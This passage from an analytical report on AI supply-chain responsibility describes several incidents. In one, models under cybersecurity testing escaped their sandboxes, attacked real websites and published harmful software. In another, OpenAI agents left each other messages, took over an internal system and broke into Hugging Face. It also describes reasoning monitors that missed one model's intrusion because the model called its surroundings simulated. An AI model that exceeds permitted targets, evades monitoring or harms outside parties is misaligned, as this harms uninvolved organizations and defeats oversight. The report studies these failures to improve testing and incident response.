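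An alarm of roughly this kind worked better for the UK government's AI Security Institute. In a separate test that began on July 25, the institute deliberately gave models internet access, and some of them took actions outside the permitted targets. OpenAI (2026), whose model was responsible for two of the 19 events, reports that the institute's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on July 28. The institute contained the activity within about an hour of detection. Detection took three days, which is much better than six months, but a different kind of intrusion might have moved too little data to attract attention.

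Neither firm's account explains what each had understood about the internet connection. Irregular says the access was unintentional, but also that realistic tests sometimes need controlled internet access. CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* noted that the company gave few details about its fix. Perhaps Irregular offered some tests with a connection and some without, and nobody wrote down which kind Anthropic was getting. If so, one row in a responsibility table would have exposed the disagreement: "Internet access: none. Irregular confirms this before every run and sends Anthropic the result." Irregular now plans a clearer process for agreeing on each test's setup and assumptions with the customer.

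The two firms also describe the extent of the problem differently. Irregular traces it to a single test scenario and regards its customers' later disclosures as the same underlying issue. Anthropic says each of its first three incidents involved a different scenario. This affects the remedy, because Irregular could switch off one faulty scenario, but a fault shared by several would have to be in the environment they run in or in how the firms set up their tests.

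### New rules for outside testers

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company had relied largely on one protection, the configuration of the test environment. The company had spent months tightening security around its own models and agents, but this work had missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all".

Anthropic has asked every organization that tests its unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards to commit to a set of practices:

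- Test machines have no internet access by default and can connect only to the model itself. The tester verifies this before every evaluation.
- Before starting, the tester has the model look for ways out of the test environment, under close human supervision and ideally inside a second sealed environment.
- The tester confirms that the task has a solution, because a model that can't reach its target tends to look elsewhere.
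- The instructions state which targets and actions are permitted. They tell the model not to use the internet, instead of telling it that there is none.
- A monitor follows the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic throughout. If the model goes out of bounds, the monitor ends the exercise and alerts a person.

If a test needs internet access, Anthropic will work with the tester to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that strays. Anthropic follows the same practices for its own tests. Outside testing has resumed.

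The rules clearly assign the checks and live monitoring to the tester, and setting the conditions to the developer. They are less clear about oversight, since they don't provide for Anthropic to inspect a tester's environment or receive proof of each check. Anthropic did promise in July to do "more rigorous assurance work" with its vendors, which may include inspections.

### How the explanation changed

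In July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software that runs a model through a test, and an alignment failure is a fault in how the model itself behaves. Anthropic argued that the models had been misinformed about the internet, so it was arguably reasonable for them to treat real systems as part of the simulation.

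In the September assessment, Anthropic withdrew much of this. It concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that favored continuing, and had been willing to risk harm to finish a narrow task. It also regretted using what the models had written to make strong claims about what they believed.

The experiments behind this conclusion focused on Claude Mythos 5, the model that had published the harmful software. Researchers showed fresh copies of the model the information it had received during the incident, one piece at a time. The copies judged that 79% of the pieces came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognized signs of real systems in its written reasoning in only about 1% of its steps.

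The researchers also replayed parts of the incident with stronger evidence that the internet was real. The model wrote more often that its target might be real, but it went ahead about as often as before. It abandoned its original route only when a line of text stated outright that the target was a live machine on the public internet.

A reminder to stay within the named targets stopped the model 90% of the time if it came immediately before the model's next step, but only 40% if the model had taken three steps since. The runs that led to intrusions lasted between 10 and 34 hours, so an instruction given at the start might have lost its effect long before the end. It could still help prevent a model from straying outside the targets in the first place, which these replays did not test, but the live monitor looks like the more important of the two precautions in the new rules.

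The choice of monitor matters too. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run, and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. In its reasoning, the model repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated, and the monitors treated this as true. After the incidents, Anthropic built live monitors that block suspicious actions, and these caught the behavior reliably.

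Under the July explanation, the two firms shared the blame for a badly run test. Irregular's machines had an open connection, Anthropic told its models the opposite, and neither firm checked. The September findings also identified a fault in the model. Anthropic had trained the model and had not found the fault in its own checks before release. This increases Anthropic's responsibility without reducing Irregular's. Developers send unreleased models to a tester because nobody yet knows how they will behave, so the tester has to allow for bad behavior. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened on properly isolated machines.

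There is also evidence that the test environment was to blame. Models from both Anthropic and OpenAI attacked a real website whose name matched that of a fictional target, so one developer's training methods can't be the whole cause. Irregular argues that the episode reveals little about any particular model, because most leading models could have broken into such a poorly protected site. But a model that can break in may still decline to. When Anthropic recreated the situation in a simulation, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The simulation was designed to provoke bad behavior, so the gap between the models is more informative than the percentages.

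Anthropic had little commercial reason to shift the blame from a faulty connection to its own product, which makes the September account easier to believe, but it is still the company's assessment of itself. METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents, at first for eight weeks, with access to the transcripts and to Anthropic's employees, who may share confidential information. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was also starting to get employee-like access to the company, and that METR would publish its risk assessments. METR did not appear to have published its findings on the incidents by early December. It would also need to question Irregular to establish what each firm thought they had agreed.

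### Compared with a sponsor and its CRO

Anthropic was roughly like a clinical trial sponsor, with Irregular as its contract research organization. Under the ICH guideline, a sponsor keeps any task that its agreements don't assign to someone else, so Anthropic would have had to check the connection unless a document gave that job to Irregular. No such rule covered these tests. Anthropic wrote in July that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". This resembles a sponsor's retained responsibility, but Anthropic took it on voluntarily and could give it up.

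Like a contract research organization, Irregular worked for several clients. Each developer could search only its own transcripts, so only Irregular could see that models from different companies were attacking the same website. The generic drug makers that used Semler were in much the same position.

The comparison is weaker on access. A sponsor sends monitors to hospitals because the original records are there, whereas Anthropic already had its transcripts. Once it started looking, it found three incidents by the next day. Better contractual inspection rights would have helped Anthropic check Irregular's machines, but it didn't need them to discover that its models were breaking into machines belonging to other people.

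The organizations at risk in these incidents also differed from trial participants, who have agreed to take part and whose doctors can look for signs of harm. The organizations had no connection with the tests and no reason to expect an attack, so neither firm could rely on them to report one.

Unlike a drug in a clinical trial, an AI model may also try to get out of its test environment. A monitor who visits a drug trial every few weeks can still find a badly stored drug in time to protect later patients. But the harmful software was public for only about an hour, and outside systems ran it in that time. Monitoring a test like this has to be continuous, and whoever does it must be able to stop the run.

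A contract research organization works on the sponsor's behalf, whereas a developer hires outside testers partly to get an independent opinion of its model. The more closely Anthropic supervises Irregular, the less independent that opinion may become. One way to avoid this would be to let the developer inspect the network connections and stop a dangerous run, but give it no say in how the tester scores the model or what the tester reports.

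## Change notification: who must be told, when, and who may refuse

An ambulance service whose rankings get worse in March will find the cause much faster if someone told it what changed in February. Drug manufacturers handle this with a procedure called change control, which settles in advance who may propose a change, who tests it, who approves it and who must be told. The FDA considers change control one of the most critical parts of a quality agreement.

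Either the owner of a drug or the factory it hires may propose a change. The two companies agree beforehand which changes need the owner's approval and which the factory can make without telling the owner. They also agree who will validate the process again before the change takes effect, and which changes they must report to the FDA.

The FDA lets the companies decide which changes need only notice and which need approval, but lists eleven subjects they should cover, from suppliers and test methods to lot numbers. One is a change in which other products share the factory's equipment or building. The contamination at Emergent shows why that is worth covering. Requiring approval for everything on the list would probably be a mistake, because an owner who has to approve every new shipping method will soon approve changes without reading them.

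### A veto with no duty to stop

In the last of the FDA's hypothetical scenarios, a factory tells a drug's owner that the powder for the drug is separating, which can leave some doses too strong and others too weak. Adjusting the equipment doesn't help, and the factory concludes that it must redesign the process and change some components. The quality agreement requires the owner's approval for these changes, and the owner refuses. The factory keeps making the drug the old way and so violates the manufacturing rules.

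The FDA comments only that owners may be reluctant to approve changes, even necessary ones. But the factory's only lawful option was to stop production, because the agreement barred it from fixing the process and it could not legally keep using the process unfixed. The agreement let the owner block the repair but did not specify what would happen next, and production continued.

A better agreement would still let the owner refuse a change, but if the factory had declared in writing that the process was unsafe without it, production would stop until the two companies agreed on another remedy. The owner would then have to compare the cost of a redesign with the cost of having nothing to sell. A factory might abuse this by claiming that every upgrade it wants is needed for safety, so the agreement should also name an outside expert who can rule on the claim within a few days.

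The ambulance service could end up in the owner's position. Suppose the vendor discovers that its software ranks strokes too low and proposes new ranking rules. The service refuses them because it can't retrain its dispatchers before the winter rush. That may be reasonable, but until the service accepts the fix, it should rank suspected strokes by hand.

### Changes the ambulance service doesn't make

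More often, the service won't get the chance to refuse, because several other organizations can change the software's behavior without any action by the service.

| Change | Who can make it | How the service might first notice |
|---|---|---|
| New weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) behind the same name | Developer or host | Some kinds of call get different priorities |
| A stricter safety filter | Developer or host | Calls about overdoses come back without a ranking |
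| A reworded system prompt | Vendor or host | Priorities shift, perhaps only for unusual calls |
| Removal of a setting | Developer | Error messages, or different rankings for identical calls |
| Retirement of a model version | Developer or host | The software stops, or a different model answers |
| A new subcontractor that handles the text of calls | Any of them | Probably never |

Removing a setting can matter to people other than programmers. A vendor might set a model's "temperature", which controls how much randomness goes into its answers, to zero so that the same call nearly always gets the same ranking. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* records that the company removed this setting from the version of its programming interface dated October 21, 2026, and recommends guiding the model through its instructions instead. A vendor that moves to the new version would have to check how consistent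 its rankings still are.

### What developers and hosts promise

Developers make their clearest promises about model retirement. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three months for specialized variants. Notice for preview models can be as short as two weeks, and OpenAI may give less notice for safety or compliance reasons. Anthropic promises at least 60 days for publicly released models and doesn't give much more. On November 23, 2026, it announced that Claude Opus 4.5 would retire on January 22, exactly 60 days later.

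Microsoft, which hosts OpenAI's models and others, normally sets a model's retirement date 18 months after launch and sends a reminder at least 60 days before retirement. It also promises that the weights of a generally available model stay fixed and that security patches don't affect its outputs. These promises probably matter more to the ambulance vendor than a long notice period, because they mean the model won't be replaced before its retirement date.

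| Company | Notice before retirement | Whom it emails | What happens to requests afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months; 3 for specialized variants; perhaps 2 weeks for previews | Customers actively using the model | They fail |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Customers using the model through Anthropic's own interface | They fail |
| Microsoft | 60 days; 30 for previews | Account owners with the model in use | Most move to a replacement, unless the customer has opted out |
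| Google (Gemini API) | From none to over three months in 2026 | Varies | Many now go to a newer model |

Most of these promises are on help pages, which the companies can rewrite. In August 2025, Anthropic's *Model Deprecations* promised at least six months' notice, subject to a footnote. By October, Anthropic was promising 60 days. OpenAI gave the full six months for GPT-5, but on October 14, 2026, it announced that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would shut down three months later, on January 14, and listed no safety or compliance reason. A customer soon complained on OpenAI's forum that the shutdown came "without required notice".

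Developers' contracts are vague about when customers must be told of a model change. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* require 30 days' notice of changes to the terms, but the clauses on service, suspension and amendment don't guarantee notice of changes to a model. Anthropic can also suspend a customer's access if it sees a risk to its services, and need only make reasonable efforts to warn the customer. A 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement required an email if an update "materially reduces the Services functionality". A new model that is better at almost everything but worse at assessing breathlessness might not meet that description, and OpenAI would make the initial decision about whether it did.

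Customers have more protection when a developer hires a new company to process personal data. Under Anthropic's *Data Processing Addendum*, they get reasonable notice before the new company sees their data and have 15 days to object on privacy or security grounds. Silence counts as consent. An objection leads to good-faith talks, but customers have no veto. The clause does not cover subcontractors that never handle customers' personal data. None of the retirement policies in the table covers changes to safety filters.

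The emails may also not reach the people who need them. Anthropic tells customers on cloud platforms to check retirement dates themselves, and Amazon Bedrock sets its own retirement schedule for Claude models. Anthropic's *How do I view and sign your Data Processing Addendum (DPA)?* says the platform's terms apply to anyone who uses Claude through it. Microsoft emails the account's owner, who at a small vendor could be a bookkeeper. Nobody notifies the ambulance service, so its contract should require the vendor to pass on any notice within a couple of working days.

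Staff who use an ordinary chatbot get even less warning. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed older models from consumer ChatGPT accounts with "no deprecation period at all" (Willison, 2025). After customers protested, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal. On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on February 13 (OpenAI, 2026). A shift supervisor who relied on it as a backup for ranking calls would have had fifteen days to find a replacement.

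### Failing or switching silently

When OpenAI or Anthropic retires a model, requests to it fail, and the vendor finds out immediately. Google increasingly sends requests for its retired models to newer ones instead. On October 8, 2026, Google announced that requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash, which it had released eight weeks earlier, were now going to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Its changelog contains no earlier warning.

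Google's assurances can also be short-lived. It told customers on September 18 that it had not deprecated its Gemini 2.5 models and would serve them until further notice. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which collects Google's announcements, shows that Google gave that notice on November 2. From December 1, requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro went to Gemini 3.8 Flash, which has several incompatible settings. Google has also given two weeks' notice that Gemini 4 Argon requests will go to Gemini 4 Carbon, and warns that Carbon can take longer on complex tasks. A delay of a few seconds could matter to an ambulance dispatcher, though not to most customers.

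Microsoft lets customers with standard deployments choose whether a deployment moves to a new version when one becomes the default, moves only when the old version retires, or never moves and stops working at retirement. The last option lets a vendor refuse the new model but forces it to stop using the old one at retirement, a combination the drug factory's agreement lacked.

For emergency calls, stopping the software seems safer than silently switching models, provided that dispatchers can rank calls by hand. They would notice an outage at once but might use an untested model for weeks without realizing it. An outage on a busy night such as New Year's Eve would still be disruptive, so the vendor should move to a tested replacement well before the deadline and keep the refusal to switch as a safeguard.

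Customers can't always test the replacement model before an upgrade. Microsoft usually offers it on its global service about 90 days ahead, but some upgrades bring a model to a region where customers couldn't use it before. When Microsoft retired two versions of GPT-4o on March 31, 2026, it moved regional deployments to GPT-5.1, which it had never offered as a regional deployment. An ambulance service whose privacy rules kept patients' calls within one region might not have been allowed to test the new model on those calls before the switch.

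### The bill that revealed a new model

Some customers choose an alias, a name that always refers to the latest version of a model, and so agree in advance to future changes. Google explains in its cloud documentation that these aliases move to new versions automatically. In its Gemini changelog, Google recorded that the alias for its Flash models moved in January and May 2026. It announced Gemini 3.6 Flash in the July 21 entry without mentioning the alias, but the alias began pointing to the new model around that day.

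One customer noticed the change from its bill. It had budgeted roughly $21 for about 47,800 short classification requests, but they cost between $220 and $250. The new model reasoned at length before each answer by default, and Google charged for that hidden text. The customer attributed the whole increase, including a fivefold rise in prices, to the July move. But some of the increase probably began earlier, because the alias had already moved to Gemini 3.5 Flash in May, and Google described 3.6 as the cheaper of the two. If so, the customer had missed a change that Google did announce.

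Ranking emergency calls also involves sending short texts and getting back a category. If the July change had altered the categories but not the price, this customer might not have noticed. The customer responded by specifying an exact version, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. That choice was lucky, because Google has kept that model running while redirecting requests for the other two main Gemini 2.5 models.

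### How far behavior moves between versions

In the best-known study of this question, now mainly of historical interest, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou gave the same tasks to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. Accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%. The share of programming answers that ran exactly as delivered fell from 52% to 10%, mostly because the June version put formatting marks around its code. With the marks removed, the June code ran more often than the March code.

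A better model can still break a product. If the ambulance software is built to read a bare number and the new version returns a sentence containing the number, the call may get no priority even though the model ranked it correctly. The vendor has to test the whole product, including the code that reads the model's output.

Hosts can also change a model when its developer has not. In 2024, Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin tested 31 commercial services that offered four of Meta's openly published Llama models. They sampled answers from each service and compared them statistically with answers from the weights Meta had published. Eleven of the services gave a detectably different mix of answers. The test doesn't show whether those answers were worse, but the results suggest that a model's name isn't enough to identify what a customer is getting.

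A larger and more recent change appeared in Anthropic's simulation of its 2026 security incidents, where Claude Mythos 5.1 behaved far better than Mythos 5 despite the small change in version number. None of this work tested emergency calls, and there is no obvious way to use results on prime numbers or simulated break-ins to predict how a new version will handle a call about a stroke.

If a new version newly misses 3% of life-threatening calls and newly catches another 3%, its overall score stays the same. But the patients it newly misses might all have chest pain, so the vendor should examine the calls that the two versions classified differently as well as the totals.

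### Approving changes in advance

Asking the ambulance service to approve every update would be slow, and could be dangerous when a repair is urgent. American law has allowed a different approach for medical devices since December 2022. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan along with its device. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can later make the changes it describes without a new application.

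In its 2024 guidance on predetermined change control plans for AI devices, the FDA asks for a description of the intended changes, a protocol for developing, testing and introducing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The maker of software that reads heart scans could plan to retrain it for a new brand of scanner and commit to releasing the update only if it reaches a stated accuracy. If the update fails the test, the maker can't release it under the plan.

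The ambulance service and its vendor could write a private version of this. The vendor could move to a new version of the same developer's model without asking if the new version passed an agreed test on emergency calls and the service received the results two weeks before the switch. The vendor would need separate approval to use a different developer's model or to rank a new kind of call. The EU's rule on substantial modification is somewhat similar because it exempts changes that the provider planned in its first assessment.

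The comparison is weaker here because a device maker plans its own changes, whereas the vendor doesn't know what the developer's next model will be like. The vendor's plan can specify the test and the pass mark but not much about the change itself. The vendor also can't return to the old version after the developer has retired it, so a promise to reverse a bad update is useful only if the vendor switches to the new version weeks before the old one is retired.

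### How many emergency calls a test needs

Suppose the current version correctly flags 95% of life-threatening calls and the new one would flag 92%. Three more patients in every hundred would wait longer than they should. To detect a drop of that size using separate samples of calls for the two versions, the number of calls needed for each version is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.92 × 0.08) / (0.95 − 0.92)² ≈ 1,060.

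The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5% level, which gives a false alarm one time in twenty when the versions are equally good. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, so it would detect a real drop of this size four times out of five.

If the service receives 150 life-threatening calls a month, it would need about seven months of live use to collect 1,060 on the new version. By then the new version would have ranked about 32 more of those calls too low than the old one would have. Even six months would be too short to collect 1,060 calls, and Anthropic's 60 days would yield only about 300. With 300 calls for each version, the service would have roughly a one-in-three chance of detecting the drop.

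Replaying past calls through both versions before the switch is much better. It takes hours, puts no patients at risk, and needs fewer calls because each one serves as its own comparison. If 4% of the calls were caught only by the old version and 1% only by the new one, about 430 calls would be enough. If the figures were 6% and 3%, the test would need about 780. The service would have received 430 such calls in the past three months, but it can use them only if somebody kept the text of each call together with what the crew found.

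The vendor is best placed to run this test because it has access to both versions and can combine records from several customers. Forty services of this size would together record 1,060 life-threatening calls in under a week. The developer has no crew findings, and a single service may have nobody who can run the software outside its normal use.

But the vendor also wants the new version to pass, and it may have written its instructions with some of the same calls in mind. As a safeguard, the services could send the vendor the text of calls it has never seen and withhold the crews' findings. The vendor would return the rankings for the services to score. Afterwards, the services could release the findings for the calls that were ranked incorrectly, so that the vendor could look for the cause.

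The services should also be careful about accepting "no significant difference" as a pass, because a small sample can easily produce that result and it looks reassuring on an approval form. A stricter rule would let the vendor switch only if the results ruled out a drop of more than three percentage points. For the same 80% power, that rule would require about 830 calls per version in separate samples, assuming that both versions' true flag rate is 95% and that the test allows a 2.5% chance of passing a version that is three points worse.

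If the records are ready, 60 days is probably enough time to replay the calls, have clinicians review the disagreements, revise the vendor's instructions and test again. Google's two to four weeks would be very tight. The period should start on the day the vendor can try the replacement, since an earlier email is of little use for testing. The vendor's contract with the service should reserve perhaps the last 30 days for the service's decision and for training dispatchers.

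If the new version fails, the service can refuse it but usually can't keep the old one. Microsoft doesn't extend retirement dates, though OpenAI sometimes sells dedicated capacity for continued access. A vendor that has already tested a second developer's model could offer that model instead. Otherwise the service would have to go back to ranking calls by hand, and it should check whether it has the staff to do so before it signs the contract.

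## Harm response: who reports, who stops the system, who tells those affected

Suppose a new version of the ranking software passes its tests but gives a low priority to a caller having a stroke, and she dies before a crew reaches her. The ambulance service can stop using the software within minutes, but finding out why it failed may take the vendor, the host and the developer weeks. Meanwhile somebody has to warn the other firms, report the death, save the evidence and talk to the family. The law doesn't always assign each of these steps to the party best able to take it.

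| Step | Who can act | Who must act once the EU's high-risk rules apply |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the error | The ambulance service, and the vendor if it gets the crews' findings | Both must monitor, but neither has to compare rankings with findings |
| Tell the other firms | Whoever finds the error | The service must tell the vendor; suppliers' duties depend on their contracts |
| Report to the authorities | Anyone who knows of the death | The vendor must report, and the service must also inform them |
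| Stop the system | The service; any of the other three by cutting off access | The service, if following the instructions may create a risk |
| Correct the fault | Whoever controls the faulty part | The vendor |
| Preserve evidence | Each firm, for its own records | The service and the vendor, for logs they control |
| Tell the family | The service | Nobody, under the AI Act |

More parties can stop the system than can stop it safely. If the developer withdrew the model at three in the morning, forty ambulance services would lose their call rankings at once, and some might not have enough staff to rank calls by hand. The developer should phone the vendor before withdrawing the model, but it may not know that the vendor exists.

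The last row shows a gap in the Act. People affected by certain high-risk decisions can ask the deployer to explain the system's part in them. But the family would have to suspect that software was involved before they could ask, and it isn't clear that they could use the patient's right after her death. National health law may fill the gap. England, for example, requires health-care providers to tell patients or their families about serious safety incidents.

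### The AI Act's order of notice

Under Article 26 of the AI Act, a deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider, then any importer or distributor and the market surveillance authority (the regulator that polices products in use). If the deployer can't reach the provider, it takes over the provider's reporting duty.

The provider's own duty is in the European Commission's *Article 73*, the official online text of that article. The time limit depends on the harm:

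| Harm | Latest day for the report, counted from awareness |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement of the law | 2 |
| Death | 10 |
| Any other serious incident | 15 |

These deadlines are outer limits. The provider must normally report as soon as it establishes that the system probably contributed to the incident, or, after a death, as soon as it suspects this. It can send an incomplete report first and finish it later. It must then investigate without delay, assess the risk and correct the fault. The authority has seven days from receiving the report to take appropriate measures.

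During the investigation, the provider must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause. A well-meaning engineer at the vendor could easily break this rule by rewriting the instructions on the night of the death. Going back to ranking by hand protects patients without altering the system, so the vendor can copy the faulty version and inform the authority before starting a repair.

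Under Article 73, the reporting deadline runs from when "the provider or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident. "Where applicable" may refer only to a deployer that has to report because it can't reach the provider. If so, the vendor's ten days begin when the vendor learns of the death. But the phrase could also mean that they begin when the ambulance service learns of it, even if the vendor hasn't. The first reading is fairer, since a vendor can't report a death it hasn't heard of, but a cautious vendor would plan for the second.

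Article 73 does not require the host or the developer to help the vendor investigate. Schnurr concludes that any such duty has to come from the written agreements under Article 25(4), and warns that voluntary cooperation may break down when an incident makes it most necessary. A vendor that reaches a model over the internet typically can't see the supplier's logs. Schnurr suggests that agreements should also cover incidents in other products built on the same model. Under such an agreement, if a hospital in Spain found that the model misread reports of slurred speech, the developer could warn the ambulance vendor before anyone died.

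Article 55 of the EU AI Act, quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires the provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk to report relevant information about serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". But the developer can report the stroke only if it learns of it, and the Act doesn't require the ambulance service to tell the developer.

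### When the deadlines begin to apply

Article 73 nominally took effect on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*. The amending *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems but not Article 73, which is in a different chapter. However, Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems, and one of the postponed sections contains the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk. The better view is therefore that Article 73 follows the same timetable as the other high-risk duties, so the ambulance vendor's deadlines would apply from 2 December 2027.

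If the ranking software is also legally a medical device, its maker reports deaths under the EU's medical-device rules, and Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights. The vendor needs to settle that classification before it sells the software, so that the reporting rules are already clear if someone dies.

The Commission was supposed to publish guidance on Article 73 by August 2025, but issued only a draft and a reporting template that September (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). A final version did not appear to be out by early December 2026. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes reporting as an early warning system that should let authorities spot harmful patterns, much as a vendor can by pooling its customers' results.

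### Separate clocks for medical devices

American medical device rules (21 CFR Part 803) set a separate reporting deadline for organizations that use a device. Hospitals and other "user facilities" have ten working days to report a death that a device may have caused or contributed to. They must send the report to the FDA and to the manufacturer, if known. They must report serious injuries to the manufacturer, or to the FDA if they don't know who made the device.

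The manufacturer must report a death, a serious injury or certain malfunctions to the FDA within 30 calendar days of learning of them. The deadline is five working days if the manufacturer has to act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health, or if the FDA has asked for faster reports. User facilities include ambulance providers, so if the ranking software were a medical device in the United States, the ambulance service would have its own reporting deadlines.

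The American rules also define whose knowledge counts. A manufacturer is generally aware of an event once any of its employees is, and a facility is aware once its medical personnel have information that reasonably suggests a reportable event. Article 73 contains no such definition, so a European vendor could argue that it wasn't aware of a death until its compliance department read the email reporting it, even if the support desk had opened that email a week earlier.

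Under both systems, the regulator hears about a death directly from the organization that saw it. The European rule is faster on paper because it requires a report "immediately", while the American rule allows ten working days. But Article 26 requires the service to inform the provider first, so a nervous manager could wait for the provider's reply before calling the regulator. The American deadline applies whether or not the manufacturer replies.

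### A death, day by day

The timeline below assumes that the EU's rules apply and that the woman dies on a Monday, day 0. The host keeps the text of calls for 30 days, as AWS may for some models. In both versions, the ambulance service finds on day 7, through its weekly comparison, that the software ranked her stroke too low.

| Day | Prompt handover | Slow handover |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The patient dies | The patient dies |
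| 7 | A clinician finds the error; the service switches to ranking by hand, phones the vendor and informs the authority | A clinician finds the error and emails the medical director, who is on leave |
| 8 | The vendor warns its other customers and asks the host and developer to save their records | The software keeps ranking calls |
| 9 | The vendor sends the authority an incomplete report | |
| 16 | Last day for the authority to take measures | |
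| 17 | Last day for the vendor's report, if the service's awareness starts the clock | The same deadline passes before the vendor has heard of the death |
| 21 | | The director returns, stops the software and tells the vendor and the authority |
| 30 | The host deletes its ordinary copy of the call, but has already saved another | The host deletes its only copy |
| 31 | | The vendor reports on the last day allowed if its own awareness starts the clock, then asks the host for the text of the call |
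| 38 | | Last day for the authority to take measures on the vendor's report |

The authority's deadline has moved from day 16 to day 38 because one handover was delayed by two weeks and the slow vendor also used all ten of its days. If the vendor kept no copy of the call, the investigators have lost the text that the model ranked. The developer can still test the model on similar calls, but it can't reproduce this one.

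The wait harms other patients. In the earlier example of an update that doubled the rate of wrongly ranked strokes, forty ambulance services would together have about 80 extra errors a month. In two more weeks of use, roughly 37 more callers with strokes would wait too long.

Under the American device rules, the service would have to report to the FDA by day 21 in both versions, because the clinician who found the error on day 7 counts as medical personnel. In the slow version, the manufacturer would have until day 51, a month after the FDA learned of the death, unless it had to file a five-day report.

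None of the deadlines in these rules starts on day 0. If the service is three months behind with its comparisons, it learns of the death three months late, reports promptly and appears to have complied, although it may have breached its separate duty to monitor. A contract can close much of this loophole by requiring the service to check the ranking within two days whenever a caller dies, instead of waiting for the weekly comparison. The contract could also adopt the American definition of awareness, give the vendor 24 hours to acknowledge a call to a staffed emergency number, and require every firm to save its records as soon as any of them asks.

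### What California requires of developers

Under California's SB 53, developers of the largest models must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

The law covers four kinds of incident. Three require actual harm: death or injury caused by theft of or tampering with a model's weights, death or injury caused by loss of control of a model, and harm that the law classes as catastrophic. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and must show a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

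The stroke patient's death would probably not count as any of these, because the model gave a wrong answer but nobody lost control of it. Large developers must also send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, normally every three months, as Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* explains. Such a summary might mention that a model is good at breaking into computers, but the office would be slow to learn of an actual break-in if it relied on these summaries.

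### The attack on Hugging Face

In the ambulance case, everyone who has to respond has a contract with someone else in the chain. But in July 2026 an AI system harmed Hugging Face, a company that had no part in its use. OpenAI was testing how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, could attack computer systems. For the test, OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards and isolated them from the internet. Agents running on the models escaped that isolation, inferred that Hugging Face might have the test answers, and broke into its systems to get them.

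| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| About May 26 | An internal team at OpenAI sees agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission |
| June 27 | A security alert leads responders to a test in which agents are misusing an internal system; on-call staff advise that OpenAI need not stop it |
| July 5 | After another alert, OpenAI finds that agents have taken control of that system, takes it offline and preserves its storage |
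| July 7 | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face publishes an account of the attack |
| July 17 | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
| July 19 | An alert at OpenAI reveals unusual activity linked to the test |
| July 20 | The two companies compare stolen credentials, and OpenAI tells Hugging Face that its models were probably responsible |
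| July 21 | OpenAI announces this publicly |
| July 25 | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model |

Most of these dates come from OpenAI's August technical report. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack on its own systems, as OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in its July announcement. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) shows how much a victim can do without knowing who attacked it. While it still didn't know which model was responsible, the company closed the weakness, replaced its stolen credentials, informed law enforcement and advised its users to take precautions.

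Hugging Face wanted to use leading commercial models to analyze more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attackers, but the models' safety filters blocked its requests because the requests contained real attack commands. It instead ran an openly published model on its own computers. An organization that may have to respond to an AI attack should therefore choose and test its tools beforehand, or arrange emergency access with a developer.

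OpenAI's response was much better after July 20 than before. It blocked the test, locked away the research model's weights without destroying them, and began notifying the owners of other services whose accounts the agents had used. But it had at least three earlier warnings. According to its report, the significance of the agents' messages to one another was "not apparent" to the leaders responsible for incident response in early July. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led it to act sooner. The stroke patient's case has the same weakness if the clinician's email has no effect until the right manager opens it.

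### Why nobody had to report it

Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told state lawmakers on August 10 that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, had reached the same conclusion more tentatively in July. The attack had injured nobody, so only the law's deception category could apply. They thought the models might have deceived OpenAI, but that it was harder to show that the attack demonstrated a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

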